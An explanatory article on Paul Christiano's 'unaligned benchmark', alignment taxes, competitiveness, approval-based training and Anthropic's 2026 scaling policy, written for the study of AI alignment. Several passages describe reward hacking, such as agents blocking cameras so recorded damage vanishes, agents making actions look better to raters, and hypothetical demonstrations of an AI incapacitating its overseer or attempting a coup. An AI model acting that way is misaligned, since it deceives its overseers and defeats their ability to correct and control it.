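# The unaligned benchmark: the system that aligned AI was asked to match

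## Prosaic alignment and the idea of a system to match

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, an unaligned benchmark is a concrete design for an AI that would be very capable and probably unsafe. A safer design has to come close to it in performance and cost. Paul Christiano set out the idea in a blog post of 11 March 2018. He had finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and gone on to alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center.

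Christiano's procedure is to pick one algorithm that might turn out unaligned, think through how it could cause trouble, and then look for a variant that avoids the trouble and is nearly as good. He wrote that he kept "a few standard benchmarks" in mind, and his post describes one of them, a system that learns to predict the world and searches for sequences of actions that humans would rate highly. He thought that such a system, with very powerful networks inside it, would be unsafe and would plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

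Aligned AI is compared with a rival because safety on its own is easy to achieve. In an essay on what alignment research should aim for, Christiano pointed out that anyone worried about building an unsafe AI can build a spreadsheet instead, and the question is how much they give up by doing so. Suppose a company wants software to manage a warehouse. A spreadsheet of stock levels will never deceive the staff or take control of anything, but it can't route a forklift or reschedule a late delivery either. If a competitor installs an AI that does both, the company won't keep relying on the spreadsheet for long, however safe it is. On a larger scale, Christiano worried that the further aligned AI falls short of unaligned AI, the more pressure everyone will be under to give up on alignment and accept the risk. He called an aligned system "competitive" if it avoids this problem by being nearly as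 capable and as cheap as the best system anyone could build by any means.

Describing the unaligned system in detail also makes arguments about danger easier to check. Two people who disagree about "powerful AI" may be picturing different systems. Once they agree on a design, they can point to the component that goes wrong and ask how much performance the system would lose if it were replaced.

Christiano uses "benchmark" to mean a competing system, whereas in machine learning the word normally means a task or a set of test questions with a score attached. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, opens by calling games a useful benchmark because researchers can easily measure progress on them. For the warehouse, an ordinary benchmark might be five hundred simulated working days and a count of late orders. In 2018 Christiano's competing system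 existed only as a description, so comparing a safe design with it meant arguing about whether it could do anything the safe one could not, and how many more resources the safe one would need.

### What "prosaic" assumed

To name a rival system in advance, people need a fair idea of how it would work. Christiano argued in November 2016 that such an idea might already be available. He thought it conceivable that people would build "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence) by scaling up the machine-learning methods they already had. Such a system could replicate human behaviour, but building it would reveal nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic AI alignment is research on aligning a system of that kind. "Prosaic" describes how the system is built, not how intelligent it is, and much of Christiano's concern in the essay was with superhuman systems.

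Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He argued for working on its alignment partly because a researcher in 2016 could write code that might produce superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a great deal of adjustment. The alignment proposals of the day were still research projects that nobody could write as code. Since the capable system can be written down, researchers can use it as a benchmark and try to design an aligned system that matches it. Christiano also expected a superhuman prosaic system to come from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to surpass human performance. This considerably narrowed the range of systems that an aligned AI might have to match.

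An obvious objection is that the details of future AI systems were unknown. Christiano replied that even if every possible architecture needed a completely different alignment method, knowing the right architecture in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely architecture. If p is 50%, a researcher who bets on that architecture does at worst half as well as one who knows. The bound is less reassuring when p is low, but Christiano thought there were few important choices.

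Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every solution anyone might ever think of. And if the problem is infeasible, people need to learn that early, since they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent catastrophe. This is a good reason to study the question, but not a reason to expect that a safe system could nearly match the benchmark.

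Christiano treated prosaic AGI as one possibility, and Google DeepMind has since made it a planning assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists "current paradigm continuation" as its first core assumption. In this paradigm, developers use learning and search to turn more computation and data into capability, and better algorithms make the process more efficient. The plan also covers two ways the assumption could fail. If progress stalls, much of the technical work becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm displaces the current one, many of the plans would no longer fit. A new paradigm could also make a concrete benchmark outdated. Christiano's response to that risk was that any AGI people build will probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so work on a definite model would carry over.

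### The parts of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. In the standard picture, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes at book length, an agent receives observations from its environment, updates an internal state and passes that state to a policy, which chooses the next action. In the warehouse, the agent is the control software. Its observations are camera images, stock counts and open orders, and its actions are to send a forklift to a shelf or to order more stock. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, such as one point for every order that leaves on time and a large deduction for a crushed pallet.

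The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The sum it maximises is the return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent is completely short-sighted and only the next reward matters.

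Most decisions in a warehouse affect rewards later, so the agent needs a way to tell a promising situation from a bad one before the rewards come in. It uses the value function, which gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. When an aisle is blocked at nine in the morning, the rewards have not fallen yet, but the situation's value is low because orders will be late.

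An agent can learn all this by trial and error in the real building. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach model-free, because the agent learns the best action for each state directly from interaction. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses its experience to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. It can then test a plan in the model before acting. The warehouse software could simulate a hundred ways to unload a truck, without damaging any real pallets, and carry out only the best. Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1991 was an influential early version of this approach.

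We have not yet said where the reward function comes from. In a game, the rules supply it, but a warehouse manager cannot write down a formula for a well-run warehouse. She can recognize one, and she would object to many things her formula would leave out, such as broken goods at the back of a shelf that are still included in the stock count. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts from this gap between what users want and what they can specify, and proposes learning the reward function from interaction with the user. In the warehouse, the manager scores examples of the software's behaviour, and a network called a reward model learns to predict her scores. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

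Imitation learning does not use rewards. The developers record what an experienced manager does in thousands of situations and train a network to predict her next decision. The software then does what the network predicts she would do. Because it isn't trained to maximize a score, it has no incentive to game one, but it is unlikely to run the warehouse much better than she does.

### Rewarding results or rewarding decisions

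How a developer assigns reward matters as much as which parts the agent has. Suppose that on Monday the warehouse software moves the fastest-selling goods next to the loading dock, and by Friday fewer orders are late. In outcome-based training, the reward is based on Friday's figures, and the learning algorithm credits Monday's decision. In approval-based training, an overseer who expects the move to help gives it a high rating on Monday, and that rating is the reward regardless of Friday's figures.

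Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a current version of the distinction in mathematical form. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) In simplified notation, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose, in state $s$, the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

that is, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the state $s'$ that comes next. Under MONA the policy learns to maximise

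$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The value of the next state has gone, and a human forecast stands in its place. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes and is often zero at intermediate steps, so the approval term has to supply the foresight.

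The change matters because of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. If the software parks a pallet in front of a camera on Monday and the recorded damage falls to zero by Friday, outcome-based training reinforces parking the pallet, whether or not anyone has noticed why the figures improved. An overseer who rates the action in advance sees no reason to put a pallet there and gives it no reward. Farquhar and colleagues built a toy version of this case in a small grid world with blocks and a camera. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and then scored twice, but MONA did not. The overseer didn't have to detect the trick, because she would not have recommended its first step. A grid world is much simpler than a warehouse, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the environment.

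Relying on approval limits how well an agent can perform, as Christiano had explained years earlier in *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital. He imagined an agent, Arthur, who always takes the action that his overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought. Arthur acts only when a move looks good to both of them, so the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Farquhar and colleagues use the game of Go to make the same point. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that baffled top players and proved to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance for the right reasons. Rejecting such a move in Go is purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is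 only a rough proxy, people cannot always tell whether a baffling move with a high score is a discovery or a hack.

Christiano thought this disadvantage could be greatly reduced. Arthur only predicts how Hugh would rate a choice, so the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. He can also use assistants and computers, including earlier versions of Arthur. Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners under the name "act-based" in a companion post on Arbital, and granted that all such systems have only as much foresight as their users. He argued that the users do not have to be as clever as the system, as long as they are not too far behind it. He also expected mistakes to be milder. If a bored Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, whereas an agent with slightly wrong goals has a motive to hide the error.

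Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, was not persuaded on this last point. He argued that a network trained to predict human approval might learn a rule such as "people approve of whatever maximises utility", with a subtly wrong notion of utility, and then do something irreversible. Christiano answered that it takes very little understanding of people to predict that they will not approve of being killed. They disagree about how a powerful predictor generalises to cases it has never seen, which cannot be resolved by defining approval.

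The two kinds of training also overlap, because overseers judge plans partly by how similar plans turned out. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on observed outcomes, reward hacking over several steps can return even though the agent optimises only one step at a time. Their agent also still has an incentive to make a single action look better to the rater than it is.

The 2018 benchmark selects actions by their outcomes. Its search could find the warehouse's equivalent of Move 37, which makes it hard to match, but it could also find the parked pallet, which makes it dangerous to build. Christiano chose it from several candidates at a time when the strongest game-playing programs worked by search. That leaves open whether it was a good choice and, if the most capable systems of 2026 are built differently, which system aligned AI now has to match.

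## What counts as competitive, and why it was demanded

"Nearly as capable and as cheap" could describe an aligned system that costs 1% more than its rival, one that costs 50% more, or one that costs the same but arrives a year late. Christiano wrote, more exactly, that an aligned AI would ideally be just as efficient and capable as its best rival. It would not need much more data or computation, or extra engineering for each field in which it was used. The alignment method would also let developers use whatever techniques worked best.

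That ideal is very demanding, so he added a looser test for success. The additional costs of alignment should be "sublinear", which means that the share of resources spent on alignment research and on extra computation at run time should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If $C$ is what the unaligned system costs and $A(C)$ is what alignment adds, the condition is

$$\frac{A(C)}{C} \to 0 \quad \text{as } C \text{ grows.}$$

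Suppose the warehouse company spends $10 million on its software and another $2 million on making it safe, a surcharge of 20%. If the next generation costs $1 billion and safety adds $20 million, the surcharge falls to 2%, which is the trend Christiano wanted. If safety adds $200 million, the surcharge stays at 20% and the method fails his test, although many companies could afford it.

When a commenter pressed him on what he was looking for, Christiano described a recipe for turning a research programme's intermediate products (its hardware, model class and optimisation algorithms) into a benign AI that could compete with whatever the programme was going to produce. He had first asked for a recipe that needed only a constant amount of extra work, but withdrew that requirement as too strong. The commenter objected that two programmes might each have a recipe while their combination had none,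 so somebody could merge them and build an unaligned system that no aligned one could match. Christiano hoped to deal with one technique, then another, then the two together, and he admitted that some combinations would bring new problems. An alignment method can therefore stop being competitive when somebody combines techniques, even if the method works as well as before.

### Skill, price and timing

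In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind similarly asked that alignment be "economical", meaning that training an aligned agent should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents. Any drawback would give people an incentive to create unaligned agents. Read literally, this requirement is stricter than Christiano's test, which allows an added cost as long as its share shrinks. They thought reward modeling could be economical for practical reasons. The user does not have to judge every interaction, which would be impractical for an agent that needs weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Developers can also use better reinforcement-learning agents in the same setup as they become available.

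In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it in two. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead, or a group of such teams, could use the training procedure without losing the whole lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Neither test requires matching the best system anyone could build, because careful developers who are ahead can accept slower training, and a system weaker than its rival may still be strong enough for the work.

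One of the designs Hubinger assessed trains a network to imitate a person who answers questions with the network's help. He thought it would probably be competitive to train for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He was less sure how well it would perform. It should do well enough if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but it will fall short if some tasks depend on flashes of insight that no arrangement of cooperating people can reproduce.

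In a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished resource-competitiveness from date-competitiveness. Date-competitiveness concerns when a system becomes available, which neither of Hubinger's categories isolates. In one possible world, the insights that let people build unsafe AI also let them build equally powerful safe AI, but only with far more resources. In another, a safe version would take about the same resources, but nobody knows how to make one until people have had powerful unsafe systems for a dangerous period. Kokotajlo was more worried about the delay than about the extra resources.

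A few months later, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided resources further into performance, cost and date. In its example, one project is building a system that is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build. If AI can improve itself very rapidly once it crosses some threshold, and whoever crosses first gains a decisive advantage, the better and cheaper system loses. If billions of AI agents instead take over the economy gradually over several decades, the 100 days hardly matter and the same system should win. Whether a design is competitive therefore depends on how AI development unfolds, which nobody knew in 2020.

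Researchers usually call the shortfall an "alignment tax". The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a talk Christiano gave on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In an Alignment Forum entry, markovial and Dakara explain that the tax includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. They point out that if there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system.

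Leike, by then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time of ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release.

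Leike also suggested a way to measure lost performance as extra computation. If the aligned model scores lower on some task, its developer can let it try several times and keep the best answer. The tax is the extra computation needed to restore the score. If the model always needs two attempts, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%, because it makes three extra attempts on a tenth of tasks. (Leike puts this case at 40%, which counts the first attempt as an extra one.) The method doesn't work when no number of attempts restores the score.

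### From extra computation to delay

Price and date are connected, because developers have more computation to spend each year. Suppose that the largest training runs use five times as much computation every year, and that a safe design needs $k$ times as much as its rival to reach the same capability. A developer with the same budget as its rivals can train the safe version once budgets have grown by a factor of $k$. The wait in years, $t$, satisfies $5^t = k$, so

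$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 5}.$$

For a design that needs four times the computation, this gives 1.386 / 1.609 = 0.86 years, or about ten months.

| Computation needed, relative to the unaligned design | Delay if computation grows 5x a year | Delay if better algorithms add another 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| 2x | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 4x | 10.3 months | 6.1 months |
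| 10x | 17.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 100x | 34.3 months | 20.4 months |

Both growth rates are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism. The delay grows slowly with the overhead, so even a hundredfold overhead means a delay of less than three years if computation keeps growing at that pace. If budgets only doubled every year, a fourfold overhead would mean a two-year delay, though a developer with four times its rivals' money would not have to wait.

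The right-hand column accounts for better algorithms, which each year cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third. Its figures hold only if the safe design benefits from these algorithms as much as its rival does. If the alignment method rules them out, the safe design's overhead relative to its rival triples every year. Christiano's request that alignment leave developers free to choose their techniques could therefore matter more than a method's initial overhead.

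The formula also quantifies Hubinger's training test. A developer with a one-year lead can absorb the fourfold overhead and still finish first. With a six-month lead, it can use at most $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2, times the computation. Whether a method is competitive would therefore depend on how far ahead its developer is.

### Fixed and proportional costs

Christiano's test distinguishes alignment methods that add a fixed amount of computation from those that add more as the model grows, even if both start with the same overhead. Suppose the unaligned system takes one unit of computation today and alignment adds three, so the aligned system takes four times as much. Two years later, the unaligned system takes 25 units. If the added computation is fixed, the aligned system takes 28 units, which reduces the overhead to 12% and the delay to less than four weeks. If it is proportional, the aligned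 system takes 100 units and is still ten months behind.

Leike thought that much of the alignment work of his time was a fixed cost. He guessed, very roughly, that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Improving the alignment of a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. Delays had also shortened. OpenAI took about nine months to turn the pretrained GPT-3 into a usable model, but by the time Leike was writing, it could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse code and data. He warned against extending the trend, because at some point the same techniques stop working, for instance when models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers then have to build new methods, and the fixed cost may recur.

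Christiano had the same worry about methods that do not "scale", meaning they stop working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. Such methods need continual research to keep up. He thought this would be acceptable if the research stayed small compared with the investment in capabilities, but he did not trust anyone's guess that it would.

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt plots the investment in safety that a technology requires against the investment in its capability. The ratio between them at any point is the tax. Error-correcting codes are close to a "once-and-done" solution, because engineers who have them can apply them with very little effort, while computer security is an ongoing problem because every advance in infrastructure opens new routes of attack. Most technologies involve both kinds of problem, so the required tax tends to rise to a peak and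 later settle at a lower level.

Christiano's criterion misses this because it concerns only the eventual size of the tax. A method could need ten times the computation for the first systems able to do research on their own, then less and less extra computation for later systems, and still pass his test. At the rate assumed above, it would also leave its users 17 months behind at the most dangerous moment, and they might never reach the period when the tax is low. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. He adds that AI could lower the tax by speeding up safety research more than capabilities research, or raise it by doing the reverse.

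### Why not settle for less

One of Christiano's two arguments for demanding so much concerns what researchers can know in advance. He observes that people facing an uncertain future tend to be too optimistic when they judge that a method "will probably be OK", so they need a standard that is clear despite the uncertainty. He claims that it is easy to see whether a method is plausibly competitive. A method that forbids developers to use some technique is not competitive in general, because that technique might turn out to be the best one. The size of the loss depends on how much better the technique turns out to be, which is very hard to know beforehand. Researchers who accept a "small" loss are therefore relying on an estimate that nobody has, and they can stay honest by aiming for no significant loss.

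In the warehouse, a safety team might propose software that never plans more than an hour ahead. A competitor without this rule could clearly do things the company can't, but whether the company would lose 2% of its orders or half of them depends on planning methods that nobody has invented yet.

The argument supports full competitiveness as a research target, but it does not show that a method with a moderate loss of competitiveness would lead to disaster, or help in choosing between two methods that both fall short. If every method falls short, people will still have to compare the sizes of the losses, however uncertain they are. Christiano partly anticipated this and, as with prosaic alignment as a whole, wanted researchers to aim for the goal until somebody found a fundamental obstruction to it. The losses are also easier to measure now for existing systems, because developers can train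 aligned and unaligned versions of a model and compare them, but they remain hard to know for systems nobody has built.

His other argument is about competition between developers, and it needs more premises:

1. Without a competitive alignment method, developers have to give up some efficiency to keep reliable control of their systems.
2. Developers differ in how much risk of catastrophe they will accept, and a few might even prefer unaligned AI.
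3. The most efficient systems will therefore come from whoever accepts the most risk.
4. More efficient systems take customers, money or power away from less efficient ones.
5. Cautious developers then have to accept more risk themselves or lose their influence, unless somebody restrains the reckless ones.

Christiano stated the first three almost in these terms. The last two turn the situation into the "race to the bottom" he feared. He thought regulation might stop the race within a country, although it would be very hard to enforce. Stopping a race between countries would be harder, since a government that slowed its AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less prudent one.

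The first premise can fail, because alignment sometimes improves a product. Leike noted that pretrained language models are hard to use because they are not trying to help, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. The tax on that kind of alignment is negative, so competition favours it. The race argument applies to the safety measures that developers would not adopt for commercial reasons alone.

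Leike also described how the fourth premise applies in a market. Customers who buy access to language models can switch providers easily, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the long run. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. He called this a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

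Kokotajlo accepted the structure of the argument and asked how much an unaligned AI would gain by cutting corners that an aligned one would not. If the gains are small, they decide the outcome only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. A slow contest is worse in one respect, because small advantages take years to push out a rival, but a very fast one leaves no time to align anything. He concluded that a moderate race to be first might be the best we could hope for.

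### Paying the tax anyway

Christiano did not claim that the tax had to be zero. He expected society to be able and willing to accept some tax for reliable alignment, and he wanted researchers to reduce it because a larger tax makes coordination harder. In his later work he separated efforts to pay the tax, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, from efforts to reduce it, by favouring algorithms that people can align or making existing algorithms easier to align. How large a tax people would accept is an empirical question, and he gave numerical estimates in a written discussion in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture.

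Christiano guessed that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks were significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months. In the typical scenario where things go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years, and thought anything longer would meet institutional and political resistance. Alfour put the share of investment at 1 to 5%. He agreed with Christiano's estimates of the delay, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were concerned about the risk and led the field.

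At the growth rate assumed above, a delay of three to six months would allow for a method that needs 1.5 to 2.2 times the computation of its unaligned rival, and a delay of one to two years would allow for one that needs 5 to 25 times as much. A developer that put half its resources into alignment would have a twofold overhead, or a delay of about five months. If Christiano was right, developers could tolerate the overhead of a method that fell well short of his own ideal. By Alfour's reasoning, the tolerable delay would shrink if less concerned companies came to lead the field.

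Alfour worried less about the size of the budget than about whether the money would reach work that made a difference. He thought it rarely would, because funders cannot easily tell good alignment research from bad, or from public relations after a small accident. Christiano answered that this had little to do with a race, since companies could spend 30% on alignment and waste it. In his view, competition matters if it lowers the percentage or makes people go ahead despite signs of trouble.

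Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about which signs would make anybody stop. Christiano imagined laboratory demonstrations in which an AI behaves well under a deliberately weak overseer until it is clever enough to incapacitate the overseer, along with tests suggesting that existing systems had some chance of carrying out a real coup. He thought this would be adequate evidence for the leading companies. Alfour expected people to reply that it had only happened in a laboratory. Christiano had a similar fear. In one of the scenarios he feared most, a demonstration convinces people that the risk is real, but the problem is hard to fix or measure, and the world pauses briefly and moves on.

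Developers could also get around the race argument by reserving slow, expensive and heavily vetted agents for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes. The standard argument assumes that the safety tax applies to every action an AI takes. If only one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much, the total cost rises by only about 10%. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and require everyone else to submit a request. In the warehouse, the cheap software could route forklifts while a costly, closely checked system handled changes to the software itself.

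This works only if somebody knows beforehand which tasks are dangerous. Some are obvious, such as developing and deploying the next frontier model. But an AI that wanted to cause harm could do it through actions that look routine, and the cheap system would still be handling 999 of every thousand actions. Concentrating the tax also doesn't reduce costs that arise in training the cheap system. The approach is most promising for extra checking at run time.

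A safe system might also be useful without matching its rival everywhere. According to Hubinger, an aligned system could reduce risk by demonstrating how to build safe advanced AI, helping with alignment research, or giving its owners an advantage large enough to protect everyone else. Kokotajlo pointed out that if rapid self-improvement begins at some threshold, a safe design only has to reach that threshold, even if other designs are better beyond it. A design that avoids large effects on the world might be competitive in ordinary commerce but nearly useless to a head of state who needs strategic advice.

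Leike made the most detailed case for a limited system, using the example of AI that does alignment research. Such an AI is not a commercial product, so a performance tax would not drive customers away. If the alignment work for a new generation of models would be 1% of their development cost, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%. Leike concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there was to do. But he added that the tax on each new generation must not be much higher than on the one before, or the taxes compound. Delay also remains a problem. If safe but expensive AI systems doing the research cannot keep up with capabilities, somebody has to slow capabilities down, which brings back the coordination problem that the limited system was supposed to avoid.

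### Anthropic's condition about competitors

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote a version of the race argument into its rules. Its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, published in September 2023, had committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped that commitment. Anthropic cited a collective action problem: if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This reasoning closely follows premises three to five.

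An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in various competitive situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. A model counts as highly capable if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the case that matters most to the race argument.

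The rule for a company in the lead is very close to Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness. Anthropic promises to give up its lead for safety, but no more than that. If it led by three months and computation grew fivefold a year, it could use a method that needed one and a half times the computation, but a method that needed more would go beyond what it promised.

Under another clause of the policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could implement at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay its models to do so. This clause supports Christiano's advice to researchers more directly than anything else in the policy, because it shows that a company that will not promise to bear a large cost alone will still promise to try to adopt a good method that costs it no more than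 it costs others.

The document is weaker evidence that the race is real. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it described had "not yet arisen" and said that it was preparing for one it thought likely. The policy therefore reflects the company's expectation about competition. It also reflects the company's interest, since a developer that wants fewer constraints has a reason to believe that constraints are futile. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. One would expect them to agree on this if the race argument were right, but also if they simply preferred not to slow down alone.

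The change was also smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the earlier versions already had an escape clause. The original allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Protections under the old policy therefore started high and could drop if others were careless, whereas under the new one they start lower and rise if others are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about whether the earlier promises had ever implied a pause regardless of what competitors did.

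Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they never thought a pause was likely. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly measures. But they still see a loss in the change, because a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed others to act. A published report that admits to unacceptable risk, alongside a decision to deploy anyway, will not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some may use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

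Much of what Anthropic declined to promise unilaterally is not alignment in Christiano's sense. The clearest example is protecting its models from theft by states, which now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Even a perfectly aligned model would need that protection, so Christiano's programme could succeed completely and still leave developers with security costs that careless competitors avoid.

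Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still listed the appendix on competitors in its contents. According to the policy's change log, a 2 April revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The policy therefore cannot be used to predict what Anthropic would do if faced with a dangerous model and a close rival. But competitors deciding whether to slow down cannot count on a pause that Anthropic has only reserved the right to make.

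## The 2018 benchmark: model-based reinforcement learning with search

Christiano's 2018 post describes an unsafe design that serves as a baseline for measuring how much a safe design gives up. The developer trains a world model, a reward model, and a policy with a value function at the same time. To act, the system runs a search that uses them together to compare possible sequences of actions.

### The parts and how they train

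The world model, which Christiano calls the generative model, learns from the AI's own history. The warehouse software keeps a log of everything it does and everything its cameras and stock counts show afterwards, and a network learns to predict each observation from the log up to that point. Training adjusts the network to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(o_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that step, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a 90% probability to a blocked aisle and the aisle was blocked, that step adds −0.11 to the sum. If it gave only 50%, the step adds −0.69. To imagine a whole day, the model predicts one observation, adds it to the log as if it had happened, and predicts the next.

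Christiano noted that this isn't a good way to train such a model, but his argument depends on the model predicting observations, not on how it is trained. The model learns what the camera will show when a forklift reaches the end of an aisle, but it gets no separate training on whether the goods there are intact.

The reward model learns from people's scores, the approach that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommended eight months later. In Christiano's version, people score sequences of actions together with the predicted observations, so the manager can judge next week's work before any forklift moves. The system shows her the sequences it rates highest, which makes good use of her time. It will never carry out a plan that scores 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in that score does no harm, but the same error among the top few plans can change which one it chooses.

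Researchers still propose rewards of this general kind. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a suggestion that the reward function could be a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with both its user and its environment as input.

The policy and value function learn roughly as they do in AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In each situation, a search tries out sequences of actions. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine what each move leads to and who wins. Christiano's design instead uses the world model to predict the consequences and the reward model to score them. It applies a small discount rate, so distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 693 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one.

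### One step of tree search

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself. Its search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each possible action, the program stores the probability that the policy first gave it ($P$), the number of times the search has tried it ($N$), and the average value of the situations it led to ($Q$). Suppose a truck of frozen food arrives at the warehouse, and after seven simulations the figures are as follows.

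| Action | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus $U$ | $Q + U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unload at dock A | 0.70 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Unload at dock B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Leave it in the yard | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

To *select* an action, the program takes the one with the highest $Q + U$. The bonus $U$ is a constant (2 in the table) times $P/(1+N)$, so it favours actions that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried. Here the program selects dock B. If it has already explored the situation that follows, it selects again from there, and repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not explored.

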